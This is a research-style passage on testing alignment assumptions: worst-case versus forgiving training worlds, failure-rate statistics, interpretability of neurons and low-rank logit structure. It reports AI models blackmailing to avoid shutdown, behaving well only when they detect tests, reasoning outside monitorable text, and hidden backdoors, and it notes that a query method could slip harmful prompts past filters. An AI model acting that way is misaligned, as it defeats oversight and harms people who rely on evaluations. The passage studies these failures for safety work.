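How much an artificial counterexample should worry a developer depends on whether the developer is in Adversaria or Basinland, the two extreme worlds Irving describes. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* models them on a 1995 essay in which Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that differ in which problems are hard. In one of Impagliazzo's worlds P equals NP, and in another public-key cryptography is possible. He wanted to make clear which open questions would decide which world is ours, and he didn't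 try to decide it himself.

In Adversaria, optimization finds every gap between what developers specified and what they meant. If a system is smarter than its overseers and has any incentive to get around them, a safeguard has to hold in the worst case. In Basinland, training resembles a ball rolling across a landscape with many valleys. If developers get a model close enough to a good valley, further training and help from other AI systems pull it the rest of the way, even if the data and rewards contain some errors. Developers would still need to monitor the model, because it can also roll into a bad valley.

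Suppose that one possible plan in a billion exploits a gap. If a system produces 10,000 plans and nothing favours that kind, the chance that any of them exploits the gap is about one in 100,000. Now suppose that such plans are just as rare, but that for each task the system searches a million plans and picks the highest-scoring one, and that plans exploiting the gap always score highest. The system will then pick such a plan in about one task in 1,000, or about ten times in 10,000 tasks.

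In Adversaria, then, an artificial counterexample is close to a prediction of real failure, because it proves that a gap exists and the search will probably find that gap or a similar one. Blockchains are a small Adversaria, since anyone who finds a gap can steal money. Patching one gap there doesn't remove the incentive to look for others.

In Basinland, a counterexample matters only if training could plausibly end up near it. Christiano's imagined AI that predicts people by simulating atoms might be too far from anything training produces to affect a decision. A developer would learn more from the failures of models that resemble the model in question, and repairing those failures would be real progress. Contrived cases would still help identify which feature a failure depends on.

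The two worlds can also exist side by side. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* suggests that how people train and deploy AI may determine which world they are in. Debate, for example, rewards each debater for finding weaknesses in the other's case and in the judge, so obfuscated arguments deserve serious attention even if the same model does not try to deceive anyone in its other work.

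### What would tell the two worlds apart

Irving lists several questions whose answers would help, such as which kinds of training produce robust or fragile alignment, and how optimization during use interacts with gaps in the specification. He concedes that the questions may not yet be precise enough for any single answer to settle the matter.

Experimenters could sharpen them by giving a model a small, known fault, such as a habit of overstating how well its code works, and then resuming normal training. They would measure the fault with two tests, one that contributes to the model's reward and one that training never uses. Basinland predicts that the fault shrinks on both tests, while Adversaria predicts that it shrinks on the rewarded test but persists or grows on the other. Experimenters could also start with larger faults to estimate how far a model can stray and still recover, and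 repeat the experiment with more capable models to see whether that distance is shrinking.

A fault that repeatedly disappears only where the reward can detect it would be direct evidence of Adversaria for that kind of training. Recovery on both tests would be weaker evidence for Basinland, because it would cover only faults and models like those in the experiment, and a model that recognized the second test could produce the same result. Meanwhile, Irving favours methods that would be useful in either world, such as interpretability research, which could help developers both find worst-case failures and recognize a good valley.

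## Third disputed question: can assumptions about learned models be tested?

Experiments with planted faults could help tell Adversaria from Basinland, but only if their tests measure what the experimenters think they measure. This is true of any experiment meant to support a premise about a trained model. Cryptographers ask that a falsifiable assumption come with a game and a referee who can tell who won. Some claims about trained models fit that form, and researchers have recently tested a few of them on real models. Running more tests does not make the other claims fit it.

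### A referee for a trained model

In the simplest version of the game there is no attacker. The challenger has a trained model *M*, a distribution *D* from which to draw inputs, a program *T* that decides whether a response is a failure, and a limit ε. The assumption is

Pr[*T* reports a failure on *M*(*x*)] ≤ ε,

where *x* is a random draw from *D*. For the code-review assistant, the challenger could take files from public repositories, plant one security hole in each, and count a failure whenever the assistant's report leaves the hole out. A critic wins by showing that failures are clearly more common than ε.

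In a harder version, a red team chooses the inputs. For a single fixed model, the claim "no efficient attacker can find an input on which this model misbehaves" means the same as "no such input exists". If such an input exists, so does a short program that prints it, and that program is an efficient attacker even if nobody knows how to write it. Cryptographic assumptions of this form avoid the problem by having the challenger pick a fresh key after the attacker has settled on a program. The AI counterpart of a fresh key is a fresh training run with new random starting weights. The claim is then about a training method, and the challenger needs enough computing power to repeat the training.

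| Assumption | What the challenger samples | What refutes it | Does it fit the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant omits at most 1 in 10,000 planted holes | Files with planted holes | Clearly more omissions | Yes |
| A model's output probabilities follow a stated pattern on text from a named dataset | Pieces of that text | A larger deviation than stated | Yes |
| A training method rarely produces a model that omits more holes than that | Fresh training runs | Too many bad models | Yes, but at great expense |
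| The model misbehaves on no input | Nothing, since the critic has to find the input | One bad input | Only for refuting it |
| The model would behave the same way if nobody were testing it | Nothing, since every draw is a test | No result of a test | No |

A critic can refute the claim about all inputs with one example, but tests that find no failures hardly support it, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens. The claim about untested behaviour is even harder to test. Developers can watch the model in real use, which is the right kind of sample, but they usually don't know the correct answers there, and they can count a serious failure only after it has done its damage.

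Every row also needs a program that recognizes failures. Such a program is easy to write for planted holes, but nobody can write one for "correct, useful and harmless", the property Villa and colleagues wanted to secure.

### How many tests a small failure rate takes

A model that fails each independent test with probability *p* passes all of *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean result would be only 5 percent likely:

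(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore support a failure rate of at most 0.03 percent, which would still allow 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. One failure in the tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

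The debate theorem requires a much smaller failure rate. In the example with five levels of splitting, an honest debater may lack a stable argument on at most about 2.4 questions in a million. Supporting that by sampling would require checking about 1.2 million questions and finding no exception. If an expert needed an hour for each, this would take about 600 working years.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a company writes 100 scenarios and makes 100 variants of each by changing names and dates. If the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, and the limit is 3 percent.

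Test results can also mislead when a developer chooses a model because it passed. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.03 percent. Each version has a 5 percent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If the developer releases that version and publishes its result, the result is much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the arithmetic for a single version suggests. Training a model on the test selects for passing far more strongly.

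Testing a claim about models in general requires a sample of models. Even if a regularity holds in all 23 models tested, up to 12 percent of similar models could still be exceptions. That figure assumes the 23 are a random sample, which is generous.

### When use differs from the tests

The limit of 3/*n* applies only to inputs drawn from *D*, but it can be adjusted for modest differences between *D* and the inputs in use. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests, so a limit of 0.03 percent becomes 0.3 percent. This adjustment doesn't work for kinds of input that the tests never included. If 1 percent of real requests are of such a kind, the model could fail on all of them, and the best limit anyone can state is about 1.03 percent.

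A model that can detect tests causes a different problem, because its behaviour may be unrepresentative even when the test inputs are realistic. Suppose it detects 99 percent of tests and behaves well on those, but behaves on the rest as it would in use. Only 100 of 10,000 tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03 to 3 percent. If it detects every test, the results can't establish any limit.

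Claude Sonnet 4.5 has already shown severe awareness of being tested, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They write that "our ability to evaluate a frontier model for alignment broke", and that interpretability researchers were able to fix it. Such a fix suppresses the awareness inside the network, so the evaluation then rests on a new assumption, that the suppression leaves no awareness behind and doesn't otherwise change how the model behaves.

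Developers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A safety argument that assumes a model can't plan without writing the plan down is weaker now than it was a year ago.

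### Low-rank structure

The low-rank regularity in language models' output probabilities is the clearest example of a premise that an outsider can test and would want to test for its own sake. In a table of these probabilities, with a row for each opening and a column for each continuation, a few rows approximately determine the rest.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty measured this on a range of open models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025). In their main experiments, they took up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia text, joined each opening to each continuation, and recorded how likely each possible next token was according to the model. A full table of these values would have had about 10¹³ entries, so for each continuation they kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow it. They got similar results when they repeated some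 of the experiments with 200 tokens, and with 50 random ones.

They then calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much each successive independent pattern contributes to it, starting with the largest. The *i*th value was roughly proportional to

*i*^(−α),

with α about 0.536 for the model OLMo-7b and slightly above ½ for most of the others. The value ½ is a threshold. If someone keeps only the first *r* patterns, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining values, and an infinite sum of terms *i*^(−2α) is finite only if α is greater than ½. Above the threshold, a fixed number of patterns gives the same accuracy however large the table becomes. Below it, the number of patterns has to grow in proportion to the table.

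The measurement can also give a negative result, as it did for OLMo-1b before any training, when α was about 0.374. The low-rank structure appeared early in training, so it comes from what these models learn and not just from how engineers build them.

But α is only slightly above the threshold, and small differences in it greatly change the number of patterns needed. If the power law held exactly for an infinite table, accounting for 90 percent of the sum of its squared entries would require about 4 × 10¹³ patterns at an α of 0.536, but only about 57,000 at 0.6. Golowich and colleagues also measured the error in the predicted probabilities directly, and it fell steadily as they raised the number of patterns from 5 to 500. A defence that relies on the regularity should therefore state the accuracy it needs at a particular number of patterns, not just that the table is "low-rank".

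They also used the structure to generate text. For 50 Wikipedia prompts, they wrote the prompt's row as a weighted sum of rows for scrambled, meaningless text. They then generated 15-token continuations by querying the model only on the scrambled text. The results were closer to the model's own predictions than those of every simpler method they compared, including versions of the same model from partway through training.

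This might help a user avoid a suspected backdoor by asking unrelated questions. But to find the weights, Golowich and colleagues had to query the model on the original prompt, which such a user wants to avoid. They expect that a second model could supply the weights, since the relations between rows are similar across models, but they left this for later work. An attacker might also use the method to get a harmful request past a filter that reads only the prompts.

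The regularity also supports theorems. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model has an exactly low-rank table if and only if a simple machine can reproduce the model. The machine's memory is a short list of numbers, which it multiplies by a matrix that depends on the latest token. If learning parity with noise is hard, which is one of the assumptions behind program obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can learn every such machine from samples of its text. An efficient algorithm can learn a close copy if it can query the model's probabilities. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends this result to models whose tables are only approximately low-rank, as those of real models are.

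Here, a copy is close if the probability of any event under the copy differs from its probability under the original by at most δ. If δ is 0.01, the original may do something with probability 0.005 that the copy never does. An auditor who studied the copy could miss this behaviour, so even a correct theorem based on a well-tested premise may not cover rare behaviour.

### What a single neuron does

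Researchers have also tested an assumption behind much interpretability research, that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of values by that number, and adds the result to the model's running state. Because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, researchers trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that translate a model's activity into a longer list of simpler features.

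Early evidence that individual neurons are hard to interpret looked strong. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how well anyone could explain the neurons of a small model, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron.) About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

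Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job. One neuron responds to the Titanic and seemed to respond to unrelated text as well. Closer study showed that it often responded when the next word was "boat", which an automatic tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

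Researchers get different answers if they look at what a neuron adds instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron that activates for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also for the evangelist credited with the fourth Gospel. These inputs have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". By the paper's measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

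So the old premise was testable, but the result depends heavily on who judges whether two concepts are related, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by testing predictions. AI agents write a short description of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a judge model uses the description to predict whether the neuron will fire on a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is close to the challenger's game, because the description is written first and then tested on passages that could disprove it. However, random text is an easy comparison, and passages that nearly fit the description would be a harder test.

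Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they studied at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that a fairly small number of strong activations accounts for most of the model's predictive performance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as sparse autoencoders do.

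But the 2.9 percent result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Whether larger models are easier to understand thus depends on whether the share or the number matters to the auditor. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent estimate but hasn't done so yet.

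For a safety argument, the unexplained remainder matters more than the average. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, an unexplained 2 percent is 40,000 poles. If harmful mechanisms are no more likely to be among those 40,000 than elsewhere, an auditor might accept the gap. But an auditor can't ignore them when arguing that the model has been searched and contains no plan to deceive.

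### Whether good behaviour carries over

Nearly every alignment argument assumes that good behaviour learned in training continues in new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait in 22 percent of cases. They then trained it on different kinds of example:

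| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI declines the unethical option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

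The last two rows look equally good on this test, but not on separate automated audits. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while training on the advice conversations, which resemble the test much less, improved the results. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it hides the symptom that developers use to detect the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

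By the standard of the planted-fault experiment, training the model on scenarios similar to the test looked like Adversaria, while training the same model on the advice conversations looked like Basinland.

Details that should not matter also affected the result. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A challenger should therefore vary such details, including ones the developer considers irrelevant.

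Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers wanted them to have, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on those documents. A premise such as "this alignment training produces honest models" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the models learned beforehand.

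*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public benchmarks can already measure all ten failures, so the results don't show how well such methods would work on a failure nobody has described.

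Lindsey judged at the end of 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The general premise that good behaviour carries over to new situations is therefore false, and training on the test is a counterexample. A narrower premise can still hold if it specifies the training method, the earlier training, the new situations and a failure rate. The challenger would keep those situations hidden from the developer until the test.

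Kutasov and colleagues say that a rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 describes its performance on their current tests and is not a guarantee. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

### What inspection can miss

Auditors can inspect a network itself as well as test it, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can presume that inspection will reveal everything the network will do.

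The usual reply is that trained networks need not be worst cases. In Vaikuntanathan's examples of hidden behaviour, a dishonest trainer builds a backdoor with cryptographic tools. Ordinary training has no such trainer, and there may be no reason for a network that only learned to predict text to contain anything so well hidden. The low-rank measurements and the work on neurons partly support this reply, because both found more order in real models than the worst case would allow.

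More direct evidence comes from models that researchers have deliberately given hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining helps an auditor discover what the retraining added. Some of their models contained backdoors. But the comparison requires an earlier version of the model that the auditor trusts, so it can't be used when the auditor distrusts the original training.

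Shone and Dunlap also tested methods that developers sometimes use to try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of these methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, some through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. As far as anyone knows, nobody designed those models to fool an inspector. Training rewarded them for failing to answer certain questions, and hiding the answers was enough. However, the neurons helped show what had happened, so these mechanisms could be inspected.

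In a fairer trial, one team would hide behaviours in some models, leave others unchanged, and give them all to auditors who don't know which are which. If the auditors found all of 30 hidden behaviours, the same arithmetic as before would put their miss rate below about 10 percent for behaviours of that kind. The unchanged models would show how often the auditors raise false alarms. The result still wouldn't apply to behaviours that nobody planted, which may look quite different inside the network.

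The reply also depends on how developers use their inspection tools. If they only use them to examine a model, training does not favour networks that the tools misread. If they train a model until the tools detect no problems, they select for any network that passes, including one whose bad behaviour the tools can't detect. An auditor then needs at least one inspection method that nobody used during training.
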